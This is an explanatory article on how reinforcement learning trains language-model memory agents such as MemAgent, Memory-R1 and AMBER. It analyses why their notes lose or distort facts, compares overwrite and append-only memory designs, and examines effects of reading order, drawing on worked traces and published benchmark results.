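# Observed failures of language-model memory agents trained with reinforcement learning

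## How does reinforcement learning train a language model to manage a memory?

A memory agent is a language model that writes notes while it reads or acts, and later uses those notes to answer or act. Developers build such agents for material too long for a model to read at once, such as months of chat with one user or hundreds of steps in a software project. Early memory agents followed written instructions on what to record. More recent ones learn what to record through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) traces this move from hand-built procedures toward learned memory management. The training raises scores, sometimes by a lot, but published records of the trained agents also show recurring faults, such as notes filling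 up with irrelevant material or losing facts already written down.

### Why long inputs call for notes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) reports that context windows have grown from 1,024 tokens in GPT-2 to a million or more in current models, and that some developers advertise ten million. For comparison, the US tax code is roughly 3 million tokens long, and the source code of the Linux kernel is about 300 million.

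Longer context windows require more computation. In the standard design, the model compares every token with every other, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the computation for those comparisons. Newer designs reduce this increase but don't eliminate it. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that long contexts cost up to seven times as much as short ones for leading open-weight models.

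Longer inputs can also reduce accuracy, depending on the task. Sandlund gave GPT-5.4, which has a million-token window, whole documents from OOLONG-synth, a test that asks for counts and other totals over many items. The model's score fell from 0.718 at 10,000 tokens to 0.479 at 320,000. On RULER, which largely tests finding planted facts, it scored 0.954 at both lengths. Looking something up in a long text is apparently much easier than keeping a running account of it. *LEAPS* (2026), which covers 30 models and inputs from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, also found that models got significantly worse at tracking a changing state as the input grew.

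Notes offer a way around both problems, because the model can work in a short window and carry forward only what it needs. In the experiments of *You don't need long context*, frontier models that frequently condensed their context lost little or no accuracy. Commercial coding tools already work this way. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush describe how the company Cursor trains its coding model to summarize its own work. When the text reaches a preset length, the model writes a summary of about 1,000 tokens and continues from that. The final reward for the task applies to the summaries as well as the code. They report that this method caused half as much error as a carefully written summarizing prompt. However, most of the published evidence on faults comes from much smaller research models, with 3 to 30 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), working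 on question answering, conversation and web tasks.

### Overwrite memory: MemAgent

*MEMAGENT* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model an overwrite memory, a single block of notes of limited length that the model replaces with a new version at every step. The system, MemAgent, uses Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and limits them to a window of about 8,000 tokens.

1. A program cuts the document into chunks, consecutive pieces of 5,000 tokens.
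2. The model receives the question, the current memory of up to 1,024 tokens, and the next chunk.
3. It writes a complete new memory, and the chunk leaves the window for good.
4. After the last chunk, the model receives only the question and the final memory, and answers from those.

The model starts with an empty memory. At step k, it computes the new memory m(k) from the question q, the previous memory m(k−1) and the k-th chunk c(k). The same model writes the memory and answers the question from it. *MemTrain* (2026) describes the same loop for agents that act over many turns, with each new observation in place of a chunk.

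The computation this procedure needs grows in proportion to the length of the document, because every step handles the same amount of text. The notes are ordinary prose that a person can read, which is why so much is known about how they go wrong. However, a fact stays in memory only if the model writes it out again at each step. A document of 3.5 million tokens requires about 700 rewrites, and the model can drop the fact in any of them.

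Yu and colleagues print a successful example of this loop. The model had to find where in New York the director of the romantic comedy *Big Stone Gap* is based. This is a multi-hop question, which means that answering it requires joining two or more facts found in different places, here who directed the film and where she is based. The first chunk contained neither fact, but it described Ghost, a Swedish songwriting team based in New York City, and the model recorded that in case it was relevant. The second chunk contained nothing relevant, and the model kept its note. The third chunk stated that Adriana Trigiani directed the film and is based in Greenwich Village. The model recorded both facts, kept them through the remaining chunks and answered correctly. The note about Ghost also stayed in the memory, but it did no harm in this case.

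### A memory bank: Memory-R1

A memory bank is a store of separate entries that the model changes one operation at a time. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang et al., 2025) uses one for long conversations and divides the work between two models, a Memory Manager that writes to the bank and an Answer Agent that reads from it.

After each turn of the conversation, a language model extracts the facts worth keeping, and a search step fetches related entries from the memory bank. The Memory Manager compares the new fact with those entries and picks one of four operations. The examples in the table come from the Memory Manager's instructions.

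| Operation | Effect on the bank | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | Creates a new entry | The bank records only the user's job; the new fact is that his name is John |
| UPDATE | Rewrites an existing entry | An entry about liking cricket becomes one about loving to play it with friends |
| DELETE | Removes an entry that the new fact contradicts | The bank records a love of cheese pizza; the new fact is a dislike of it |
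| NOOP | Leaves the bank as it is | The bank already holds the name John |

For each question, the search step retrieves 60 entries, 30 for each of the two speakers. The Answer Agent writes out the entries it selects as relevant, then gives a short answer. It has no access to the conversation itself, so it cannot use a fact that is missing from the memory bank.

This arrangement differs from MemAgent in two ways that affect how it can fail. Entries that the manager does not touch survive unchanged, so keeping an old fact does not depend on copying it hundreds of times; the risk is a mistaken UPDATE or DELETE. The manager also works without access to later questions, whereas MemAgent has the question throughout.

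Other systems vary these designs. In *Continuous Context Management* (2026), an agent writes an updated memory with every action, so a shopping agent can carry product details from page to page. GrepMem, the system in *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026), summarizes its context but keeps the full history in storage, where the model can search for anything the summary left out. Both systems still learn from the outcome of the whole task.

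### From a correct answer to better notes

Both systems train the model with an outcome reward, a score given only for the final result, rather than with examples of good notes. Yan and colleagues consider it impractical to label every memory operation by hand. In MemAgent, a program compares the model's answer with the reference answer and returns a reward R of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

A single reward says little, since the question may simply have been easy. The training procedure therefore runs a group of attempts at the same question, 16 in MemAgent's case. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts produce different notes and sometimes different answers. The procedure then computes each attempt's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

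A(i, j, t) = R(i) − [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(G)] / G

Here i indexes the attempt, j the step within it (a memory rewrite or the final answer), and t the token within that step, and G is the size of the group. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each successful attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failed one −0.25. Training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely. A cap on each change and a penalty for drifting from the original model keep the adjustments small.

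The right-hand side of the formula contains neither j nor t, so all the outputs in an attempt receive the same advantage. In the first stage of MemAgent's training, a typical document has about 28,000 tokens, which means six memory rewrites and one answer share that advantage. A poor rewrite in an attempt that succeeds by luck therefore gets the same credit as a good one.

If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. DAPO, the training algorithm that MemAgent extends, therefore discards such groups. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards the update is strongest when half the attempts succeed and weakens as the split becomes more uneven. GRPO, which predates DAPO, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards,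 which would turn the +0.75 and −0.25 of the example into about +1.73 and −0.58. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that this division gives extra weight to questions that nearly every attempt gets right or nearly every attempt gets wrong. They removed the division, and MemAgent also omits it.

Yan and colleagues tested two algorithms in Memory-R1. The more successful version uses GRPO and keeps the division, but its groups instead consist of alternative operations for the same new fact and the same memory bank. Each operation is applied, the Answer Agent answers from the resulting bank, and the manager is rewarded if the answer exactly matches the reference. The Answer Agent stays fixed during this phase. In a separate phase, the manager stays fixed and the Answer Agent learns from the same kind of reward. Training them separately makes it clearer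 which one is responsible for a correct answer, and comparing single operations isolates the effect of each choice better than comparing whole readings of a document. The reward still depends only on answers, so the manager learns nothing about a fact that no training question touches.

The two projects also used different amounts of training data. Yan and colleagues trained on 152 questions. Yu and colleagues trained on 32,768 synthetic questions, then on 2,560 examples that included harder documents of up to 60,000 tokens. They first removed the questions that a Qwen model could answer without any text, about half of the original pool, so that the model would have to read to succeed.

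### What the training achieved

Researchers measure these agents mainly on four types of test:

- **Multi-hop questions among distractors.** A distractor is text that resembles useful evidence but is not needed for the answer. RULER-HQA hides the relevant Wikipedia paragraphs among unrelated ones, from 50 articles up to 6,400.
- **Needle-in-a-haystack tasks.** The model must return one planted item, such as a seven-digit number, from a long stretch of irrelevant text.
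- **Long conversations.** LoCoMo consists of 10 conversations that average about 27 sessions and 16,600 tokens, according to *AMA* (2026), with 1,540 questions in common use. Each conversation would fit easily into a modern context window; it tests memory only because the reader has to work from the stored entries.
- **Web tasks.** WebArena sets 812 multi-step jobs in a browser, on shopping, mapping and other sites.

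The table gives the percentage of correct answers on RULER-HQA for the trained 14-billion-parameter version of MemAgent and for two alternatives that Yu and colleagues tested: a model of the same size built for context windows of a million tokens, and an ordinary Qwen2.5 model that reads only the eight articles a search tool ranks highest.

| System | 7K tokens | 112K | 896K | 3.5M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
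| MemAgent-14B | 80.47 | 81.25 | 75.78 | 71.09 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M, whole text | 60.16 | 50.00 | 0.00 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B with search | 78.12 | 76.56 | 74.22 | 64.84 |

MemAgent's score fell by less than ten points as the text grew 500-fold, to lengths far beyond those it was trained on. Without reinforcement learning, models using the same note-taking procedure beat the plain models, but their scores still fell substantially as documents grew, so the procedure alone does not explain the result. On needle tasks, the trained agents still scored above 95% at 512,000 tokens. On LongBench-QA, a set of shorter and denser documents, the 14-billion-parameter agent averaged 51.0, compared with 42.0 for the model it started from.

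Each length has only 128 questions, so the fall from 80.47% to 71.09% is a difference of 12 questions, from 103 correct to 91. The search tool scored nearly as high at most lengths and slightly higher at 224,000 tokens. RULER-HQA is also built the same way as MemAgent's main training data, and Sandlund criticizes the project for testing mostly on the kind of material it trained on.

The gains for Memory-R1 are smaller and depend more on the comparison. On LoCoMo, with another language model judging the answers, it scored 62.74 against 45.68 for Mem0, which has the same four operations but no training in choosing them. Both used LLaMA-3.1-8B. Yan and colleagues also trained a version to imitate examples from GPT-5, without reinforcement learning, and it scored 58.76. With Qwen2.5-7B, the two trained versions practically tied, at 61.13 for imitation and 61.51 for reinforcement learning. Much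 of the improvement over Mem0 may therefore come from training of any kind.

*Mem-π* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Memory-R1 on WebArena, with GPT-5.4-mini carrying out the tasks. On the 165 test tasks, the success rate was 27.1% without a memory, 31.9% with Mem0 and 33.2% with Memory-R1.

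## Why do facts already written down disappear when the memory is rewritten?

An overwrite memory keeps a fact only as long as the model copies it into each new version of the notes. In any rewrite, the model may omit the fact, distort it, or run out of space before reaching it.

### How long should a fact last?

Suppose a fact has the same probability p of surviving each rewrite, regardless of what happened in earlier ones. Its probability of surviving k rewrites is then:

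P(k) = p^k

Even a small risk of losing a detail at each rewrite adds up over many rewrites. *AgentFold* (2025), which presents a web agent that condenses its own history, gives the example of a 1% risk per rewrite. At that rate, a detail has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites and a 0.66% chance of surviving 500. The 1% is an assumption, though, and trained agents can do much better.

MemAgent's results on RULER-HQA allow a rough estimate of how often a rewrite loses a fact. The 14-billion-parameter agent's score fell from 80.47% to 71.09% on the longest documents, which required roughly 700 rewrites. If forgetting explains the whole drop, and the facts are equally likely to appear anywhere in the document, the agent lost a given fact about once in 2,800 rewrites. The probability p that a fact survives one rewrite is then about 0.9996. If p were 0.99, only one fact in seven would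 have survived to the end.

Yu and colleagues also tested the arrangement that should be hardest for an overwrite memory, with some of the evidence at the beginning of the document and the rest at the end. In documents of 448,000 tokens, the early evidence had to survive about 90 rewrites. If its chance of surviving each rewrite were p = 0.99, it would survive all of them only 40% of the time. Yet the agent scored 6.25 points higher than it did with randomly placed evidence.

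Models without this training lose far more. Li, Yeh and Li (2026), in *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents*, ran MemAgent's procedure on an ordinary Qwen2.5-14B model with room for 4,096 tokens of notes. The model wrote the correct answer in its notes about as often with long documents as with short ones, but with long documents it kept fewer of these answers to the end. Across document lengths, accuracy closely followed the share of these answers that it kept, with a correlation of 0.98.

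The table compares the measured retention with what p^k predicts. The predictions use p = 0.946, which matches the first row, and again assume that the answer is equally likely to appear in any chunk.

| Document length | Rewrites | Answers kept, measured | Answers kept, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112K tokens | 23 | 57.9% | 58% |
| 224K | 45 | 52.7% | 38% |
| 448K | 90 | 46.2% | 20% |
| 896K | 180 | 26.5% | 10% |

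Retention fell with length, but much more slowly than the formula predicts. A likely reason is that the model doesn't copy all facts equally well. It drops some almost at once, and those that last through the first few dozen rewrites tend to be ones it copies reliably.

An experiment that Yu and colleagues ran with the trained agent also fits poorly with a fixed risk per rewrite. They cut the chunks from 5,000 tokens to 1,928 and enlarged the memory from 1,024 to 4,096. A needle task of 512,000 tokens then took about 270 rewrites instead of about 100, but the score fell only from 98.18% to 97.92%. The formula is therefore more useful as a warning about long chains of rewrites than as a forecast. The risk in any one rewrite depends on what else is in the notes, as one of MemAgent's own failures shows.

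### How Mumbai became Faridabad

The question was where the company that employed Sachin Warrier as a software engineer has its headquarters. Warrier, a singer and composer from Kerala, once worked for Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), which has its headquarters in Mumbai. The document gave the location of the headquarters in chunk 289 and Warrier's employer only in chunk 433. Yu and colleagues show how the notes changed along the way in the appendix to their paper.

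By turn 60, the notes were filling up with irrelevant companies, including a Canadian pizza chain and a car parts supplier. The model had not yet identified which company mattered, so it saved the headquarters of any company it came across.

At turn 289, the model read about TCS and recorded the Mumbai headquarters at the top of its notes, above the list of other companies.

The chunk at turn 290 contained nothing useful. The model wrote a new opening saying so, copied out the old list of companies, and put TCS at the end. It reached the length limit partway through the TCS entry, so the notes now described TCS as an Indian multinational in information technology but broke off before the word "Mumbai".

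At turn 317, the model condensed its notes, which freed some space. The notes included a line that placed "the company's corporate headquarters" in Faridabad, another Indian city, without naming the company. The model assumed the line was about TCS and wrote that its earlier notes had already established this.

At turn 433, the model finally read that Warrier had worked for TCS. It had enough space to record this, but it combined the new fact with the false one and concluded that the headquarters were in Faridabad, and its final answer was wrong. The same notes also listed the location of the headquarters as still unknown.

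The fact was lost because it was in the wrong place in notes that were already full, not because of a random copying error. The model would probably have kept it if it had written the TCS entry first or dropped one of the pizza chains. The false entry then did more damage than a gap would have, because it gave the model no reason to keep looking.

*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found the same danger in a controlled test. A language model had to compress material into notes without knowing which fact would matter later. As the space for notes shrank, it kept eye-catching distractors and a mistaken conclusion but dropped the rule needed to correct the mistake. A model that read these notes asserted the wrong value in up to 39% of trials, whereas it always declined to answer when given an empty memory.

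### Lost evidence and lost warnings in web tasks

One remedy is to forbid rewriting. Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMBER*, trained web agents with an append-only memory, to which the model can add entries but in which it cannot change or remove any. At each step, the agent receives the task, the current page and all its earlier entries. It reasons about the page and chooses an action, then writes a new entry m(t), which a program adds to the existing list C(t):

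C(t+1) = C(t) followed by m(t)

The model no longer has to learn how to keep what it records, but it still has to learn what to record, without a separate reward for good entries. As in MemAgent, every step of an attempt receives the same advantage, based on whether the whole task succeeded.

The study used Qwen 3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models first learned from 2,328 example trajectories, with notes written by GPT-5.5, and were then trained with GRPO. For comparison, Savadikar and colleagues built their own version of MemAgent for web pages and trained it with the same models under broadly the same conditions. The original MemAgent reads documents, so the comparison is between two types of memory in one web setting and does not test the published system.

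The agents were tested five times on WebArena Lite, a selection of WebArena tasks. Tasks on GitLab, a site for software projects, were left out because the site was unstable when many copies ran at once. The reported percentages imply that 127 tasks remained.

In some trajectories, an overwrite agent lost evidence it had correctly recorded. In one shopping task, the agent had to name the reviewers who said that a product resists fingerprints well. The two reviewers, Rachel and T. Gannon, had reviews too far apart to appear on the screen together. The overwrite agent and an append-only agent both recorded Rachel after scrolling down once. When the overwrite agent reached T. Gannon's review, it wrote new notes with his name and left hers out, so its answer contained only T. Gannon. The append-only agent still had its earlier entry and named both.

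In another task, the overwrite agent had to find the most recent canceled order. It correctly recorded one from May 23, but it kept only older orders when it later rewrote its memory, and it reported one from April.

The append-only agent's newest entry can also leave something out. One task was to like every post by one user in a landscape photography forum. The agent listed all three posts in its fifth entry, but by the seventh it had dropped one. It then recalled the missing post's title, which was not on the current page and so must have come from an older entry, which an overwrite memory would have erased. The agent found the post through a search and completed the task.

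The example notes used in training probably add to this protection. GPT-5.5 had instructions to write a running summary at each step instead of only what was new. An agent that learned this habit often stores several copies of the same fact.

Overwriting also erased warnings. WebArena's browser rejects some commands and returns an error message. For example, an agent can type into a field with the command "fill", but the command "clear" does not exist. Savadikar and colleagues checked how long the overwrite agent kept such messages in its notes:

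| Steps after the message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories with the message still in the notes | 100% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 0.8% |

These messages disappeared much faster than the facts in MemAgent's documents. The agent often still needed them, although it may not need a warning again once it has switched to a valid command. After an invalid action was first rejected, the overwrite agent repeated it 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for the append-only agent. The overwrite agent repeated the action six or more times in 15.4% of these cases, compared with 3.3% for the append-only agent.

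In one map task, both agents tried "clear" at step 5 and recorded the error at step 6. The overwrite agent tried it again at step 7 and then wrote in its notes only that the field had been cleared. It used the command eight times in all and answered at step 24, while the append-only agent never repeated it and answered at step 9.

Rewriting did not cause every repeated error. In another trajectory, the overwrite agent recorded the rejected command as if it had worked and used it seven times in all. The agent mentioned the failure in its reasoning but never in its notes. An append-only memory would have kept that false entry too.

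### How large is the advantage?

The append-only agents completed more tasks than the overwrite agents at both model sizes. The ± values show the spread across the five test runs.

| Measure | Overwrite | Append-only |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, 9B | 32.76% ± 1.54 | 36.85% ± 1.68 |
| Success rate, 27B | 46.77% ± 3.18 | 48.82% ± 1.36 |
| Tasks solved in all five runs, 9B | 15.7% | 20.5% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs, 27B | 32.3% | 35.4% |

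With the smaller model, the 4.09-point difference is about five more tasks per run. If the ± values are standard deviations, this difference is about four times its standard error, so chance variation between test runs is unlikely to explain it. With the larger model, the difference halves to 2.05 points, or about 1.3 times its standard error, so the overwrite agent could easily have come out ahead in another set of five runs.

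Even the result for the smaller model needs some caution, because each agent was trained once and tested five times. Training the agents again might produce a different gap, and the ± values do not include that variation.

The advantage was also concentrated in one part of the test. The percentages work out to 26 more successes for the append-only agent over the five runs, and 14 of those came from 17 tasks on a copy of Reddit. Its success rate on those tasks was 61.18%, compared with 44.71% for the overwrite agent. With the larger model, the overwrite agent did slightly better on the same tasks, at 71.76% to 70.59%. On the 43 shopping tasks, which include the fingerprint question, the two agents using the smaller model had almost the same success rate.

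Savadikar and colleagues give illustrative examples of lost evidence but do not estimate how often such losses occur. The append-only agent succeeded more often with the smaller model, but without that estimate it is unclear how much of its lead came from keeping facts that the other agent lost. The evidence on repeated errors is more direct because it links a specific mistake to something missing from the notes.

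### Is the problem space or learning?

An overwrite memory with enough space could in principle keep everything that matters. Savadikar and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is learning to use that space. The agent must learn to copy each useful fact at every step, and it can infer little from a single reward at the end of the task about which omission caused a failure.

To test this, researchers trained the 9-billion-parameter overwrite agent on better examples before reinforcement learning. A language model drafted notes for each step of a successful trajectory. A second model checked the draft and returned it for revision if it omitted a useful fact, failed to carry earlier information forward, or kept an outdated claim beside its correction. The agent trained on these notes succeeded in 35.59% of tasks, up from 32.76%. This closed about 70% of the gap with the append-only agent,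 and the remaining 1.26 points are within normal variation between runs.

The improvement supports the learning explanation, since the same model did better with the same basic kind of memory. However, besides changing the quality of the notes, the new examples taught the agent to reason about what to keep before writing and to separate long-term facts from its current situation. Either of these lessons might have helped on its own.

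Results were also uneven across sites. Success on the store administration tasks rose from 41.71% to 50.86%, well above the append-only agent's 43.43%, but success on the map tasks fell from 17.69% to 14.62%. The learning explanation predicts that facts and error messages would stay in the improved agent's notes for longer, but the study gives no figures on this.

More reinforcement learning might have narrowed the gap as well. These agents trained for 100 steps, while the first stage of MemAgent's training alone took about 400. The trained MemAgent rarely loses facts when it works on documents, which shows that a model can learn to copy facts reliably with enough training on one type of task.

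Other experiments suggest that extra space does little by itself. When Yu and colleagues gave MemAgent a memory of 4,096 tokens instead of 1,024, its average on LongBench-QA fell from 51.0 to 48.5. They also reduced the chunk size, so the larger memory may not have caused the drop, but it did not produce a gain. Lack of space can still cause a particular loss. The Mumbai fact disappeared because the model had reached its limit, although most of the notes were useless.

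Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test by changing how the memory was divided while keeping its total size the same. They split the 4,096 tokens into four blocks of 1,024. At each step, the model sees all four blocks but rewrites only the one that has gone longest without an update, so each block goes through only a quarter of the rewrites. On documents of 896,000 tokens, the share of answers kept rose from 26.5% to 74.0%, and accuracy rose from 21.62% to 49.74%.

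Splitting the memory into blocks required no training, and part of the benefit came from copying facts between blocks. In one example, the question was what the bathroom was south of, and the answer was the office. The agent with a single block recorded the office at step 74 and lost it between steps 91 and 95. The agent with four blocks also recorded it at step 74, but copied it into the other blocks as each one's turn came, and still had it at the end.

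Smaller blocks lose less information, but they also hold less. With sixteen blocks of 256 tokens, the agent kept 96.25% of the answers, but its accuracy was 51.56%, lower than the 55.47% with eight blocks. Separate blocks also don't prevent the model from removing a fact it has labeled unreliable. In another example, the agent correctly noted that a character named Mary had moved to the hallway, but it described the sentence as unreliable and out of place in the surrounding text, and removed the note four steps later.

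Reinforcement learning still led to a higher score than separate memory blocks did. The trained MemAgent, with a single block of 1,024 tokens, scored 75.78% on documents of the same length. Li and colleagues leave combining the two methods to future work.

### What it costs to keep everything

An append-only memory grows with every step. By step 30, the append-only agent's prompt was 7,400 tokens long, while the overwrite agent's was 4,000. A third agent, which kept its past reasoning and actions but wrote no separate notes, reached 9,000. Keeping every page in full took 90,000 tokens.

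Without any of the additional training, the 9-billion-parameter model succeeded in 34.22% of tasks when it could see the full history. That is higher than the trained overwrite agent's 32.76%, though below the append-only agent's 36.85%. For tasks of about 30 steps, the main benefit of compact notes is therefore that they use fewer tokens than the full history, and a badly managed memory can cancel out the gains from training.

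Appending stops being practical for much longer tasks. On MemAgent's longest documents, even short entries of 100 tokens per chunk would total 70,000 tokens, almost nine times MemAgent's window. Savadikar and colleagues accept that longer tasks may require selecting or combining entries, and they leave open how to do this without losing something that matters later.

The agent in *AgentFold* keeps a sequence of separate summaries, each covering one or more steps. After each step, it can either store the latest result as a new summary or merge it with several earlier ones. It can leave an important finding in its own summary, where it isn't rewritten, and reduce a failed search over ten pages to one sentence. It can also wait until it knows how a search turned out before deciding what to merge. Its average context grew from about 3,500 tokens to 7,000 over 100 steps. The agent learned this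 from examples rather than reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how well it would learn the same decisions from a reward for the final answer.

Permanent storage also preserves mistakes. In the photography task, the append-only agent liked a picture of Yosemite, and the next page confirmed it. But from step 8 to step 16, the agent kept writing entries that described the post as not yet liked. It still completed the task, but it could not remove the false entries. In a real product, permanent entries could also hold private information or malicious instructions from a web page, and Savadikar and colleagues recommend separate rules for deleting them.

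*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) suggests that a ban on rewriting solves only part of the problem. The agents in this study had no reinforcement learning on memory, and they stored lessons from past problems rather than facts from a single task. When they could only add entries, they scored 50.0, which was 6.8 points higher than with ordinary rewriting. They scored 64.0 when they could also delete entries but not edit them, and 70.0 when they could only add entries and could not see the earlier ones while writing. Evidently, old notes can mislead a model as it writes new ones, as the Faridabad entry did, even if the model leaves the old notes unchanged.

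### When facts change

The facts in the examples so far have stayed true, but many facts change, such as a customer's address or the agreed amount of a refund. The new value must then replace the old one, which gives overwriting an advantage. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument for reinforcement learning agents in general, and concludes that revising memory in a controlled way is harder than preserving it.

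*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested several kinds of memory on tasks of this type. None of the systems had been trained on memory with reinforcement learning, so the results reflect the memory designs, not the effects of training. In the hardest tasks, a user gave the agent a fact in one session and changed it in a later one. The agent then had to act on the latest value, for instance by issuing the right refund. The table shows the range of success rates across three types of work and three models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5).

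| Memory | Success when a fact had changed |
|---|---|
| Search over all past sessions | 30–95% |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 80–100% |
| Store of facts in which new values replace old ones | 70–100% |
| All past sessions in order | 100% |

Search did worst because it returned old and new values together without showing which was more recent. In the initial study, which used GPT-4.1-mini, the agent acted on the latest value in only 30 of the 55 cases where search returned it. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern in a smaller test, scoring 75% with search and 100% with both rewritten summaries and the store of facts.

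These results do not count against every append-only memory. The append-only web agent sees all its entries in the order it wrote them, so its memory resembles the full record of past sessions more than it resembles the search system. A model can usually work out which value is current when it sees everything in order. The difficulty begins when the record is too long to show in full and the agent has to search it. The full record was also the most expensive option. In the simplest customer support tasks, it cost $0.00126 per session, compared with $0.00095 for the rewritten summary and $0.00066 for the store of facts.

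Savadikar and colleagues did not test changed facts separately, so we can't tell from their results how well the trained agent handles them. *Supersede* (2026) describes a way to train agents directly to keep track of such changes. An agent reads a series of sessions in which some fact changes. It cannot go back to earlier sessions, but it keeps notes of limited length that it rewrites as it goes. It receives a reward only if its final answer gives the current value, and developers can add a penalty for answering with an old one.

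Replacing a stored value can cause errors when people later ask about the old one. *PACMI* (2026) tested a system in which a language model rewrote entries in place. The system reliably identified which stored facts were out of date, but it answered only 42% of questions about earlier values correctly because its updates had erased them.

*MoM* (2026) proposes keeping both the old and new values when a fact changes, and marking which one is current. Its example is a runner whose best time over five kilometers was 27:12 and is now 25:50. An ordinary search tends to return 27:12, because the runner once stated it plainly and mentioned the new time only in passing. Under the proposal, 25:50 becomes the current value and 27:12 stays in the memory, marked as replaced. The agent can then answer questions about either time and restore the old one if the update turns out to be a mistake.

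## Why does the order of reading change what the agent remembers?

A memory agent has to decide what to write down before it has seen the rest of the text. Some facts are latent evidence, meaning that their relevance becomes clear only after the agent has read a later fact. The agent may ignore such a fact or discard it within a few steps. By the time the agent learns why the fact mattered, the chunk that contained it has left the window.

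### Bill Murray's older brother

Yu and colleagues describe a failure of this type in MemAgent. The agent had to name the younger brother of the guest star in "The Hard Easy", an episode of the cartoon *Adventure Time*. The answer, Bill Murray, depended on two facts, and the agent read them in an unhelpful order.

At turn 143, the agent read that the actor Brian Doyle-Murray is Bill Murray's older brother. Nothing had yet connected either man with the episode. It mentioned them in the opening comment of its notes, judged the information "not directly relevant to the problem at hand", and left it out of later versions.

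At turn 215, the agent read that Doyle-Murray was a guest star in the episode. It recorded this but noted that it had no information about his younger brother. The only younger brother mentioned in its notes was Ryan Truex, whose brother Martin is a racing driver. The agent's final answer was wrong.

The agent probably kept the Truex brothers because their article used the phrase "younger brother", as the question did, while the other article described Doyle-Murray as an "older brother". A tendency to save text that resembles the question would also explain why MemAgent saved the New York songwriting team and the long list of company headquarters. This tendency preserves latent evidence only if the evidence happens to resemble the question.

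Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Look Back to Reason Forward* that better note-taking alone cannot solve the problem, because the agent would need knowledge that it gets only later. This matters more in long documents, because in short ones the agent can save every plausible candidate. Suppose that one article in ten mentions a sibling and that each note takes 20 tokens. Notes on a document of 200 articles would then take 400 tokens, which fits in MemAgent's 1,024-token memory, but notes on 6,400 articles, the longest document in RULER-HQA, would take 12,800.

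### First impressions

Reading order also affects how an agent interprets what it reads. Primacy bias is a tendency to give too much weight to whatever came first. Yu and colleagues illustrate it with a question that asked for the population of the "country" where Brown State Fishing Lake, in Kansas, is located. The reference answer was 9,984, the population of Brown County.

At turn 1, the agent decided it needed the population of the United States. By turn 617, it had noted a figure of about 327 million and treated that as the answer. By turn 728, it had also recorded the population of Brown County, but it did not reconsider what the question meant.

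This is weak evidence of a bias. Yu and colleagues say the agent confused two senses of "country", nation and countryside, but the word looks like a misspelling of "county". Many human readers would also have given the US population. The case does show that an agent can keep the right fact to the end and still not use it.

*MemReread* (Ji, Weng and colleagues, 2026) contains a clearer trace. MemAgent was asked when the mother of Princess Alexandra of Saxe-Coburg and Gotha died. The first chunk included the dates of an unrelated woman, Cornelia Emilian (1840–1910), and MemAgent wrote that the princess's mother had died in 1910. Later chunks identified the mother as Grand Duchess Maria Alexandrovna of Russia and gave the date of her death, 24 October 1920. The agent read this more than once but never corrected its notes, and it answered 1910.

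Shi and colleagues found the same fault in their own agent, ReMemR1. The agent misread an early chunk listing the cars in an Australian racing championship and wrote that Holden makes the Ford Falcon and the Toyota Supra. It later read about the correct models, a sedan and a station wagon, and added them to its notes, but it left the false statement in place and based its answer on that. As with the false Faridabad entry, the agent treated its own earlier notes as fact.

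### Position in the text and order of reasoning

Yu and colleagues tested five arrangements, including the one with evidence at both ends of the document. In each, they split the key facts for a question into two groups and placed each group at a chosen point. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a random arrangement, averaged over seven document lengths from 7,000 to 448,000 tokens.

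| Positions of the two groups | MemAgent-14B | MemAgent-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning and 20% | +1.90 | +2.35 |
| Beginning and end | +2.79 | +2.23 |
| 20% and 80% | 0.00 | +0.56 |
| 40% and 60% | −0.11 | +1.45 |
| 80% and end | +0.67 | +1.00 |

The differences are small. The largest drop at any single length was 3.91 points, or 5 of 128 questions. The trained agent evidently doesn't strongly favor facts near the beginning or the end, and a long gap between two facts does little harm.

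However, the order in which facts appear in a document can differ from the order in which the agent needs them. In the Bill Murray question, the agent needed to know the guest star before it could see why his brother mattered. Yu and colleagues do not report which of the linked facts they put first. If they split the facts without regard to the order of reasoning, about half the questions that depend on order would have had the helpful order and half the unhelpful one. The same would be true of the random arrangement, so the test would show no difference even if order mattered. For example, an agent that scored 90% with the helpful order and 60% with the unhelpful one would average 75% in both arrangements.

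Shi and colleagues controlled the order of evidence in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles. For each question, they arranged the evidence in the reverse of the order in which the agent needed it and separated successive pieces by more than half the document. They report that MemAgent lost a lot of accuracy under these conditions and that ReMemR1 did far better. Both agents were trained with reinforcement learning, so this is direct evidence about trained agents.

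The test changed both the order of the evidence and the distance. The reversed order is the more likely cause of the loss, because MemAgent handled distance well in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. A test with the same distances but the evidence in the helpful order would show whether order was the cause.

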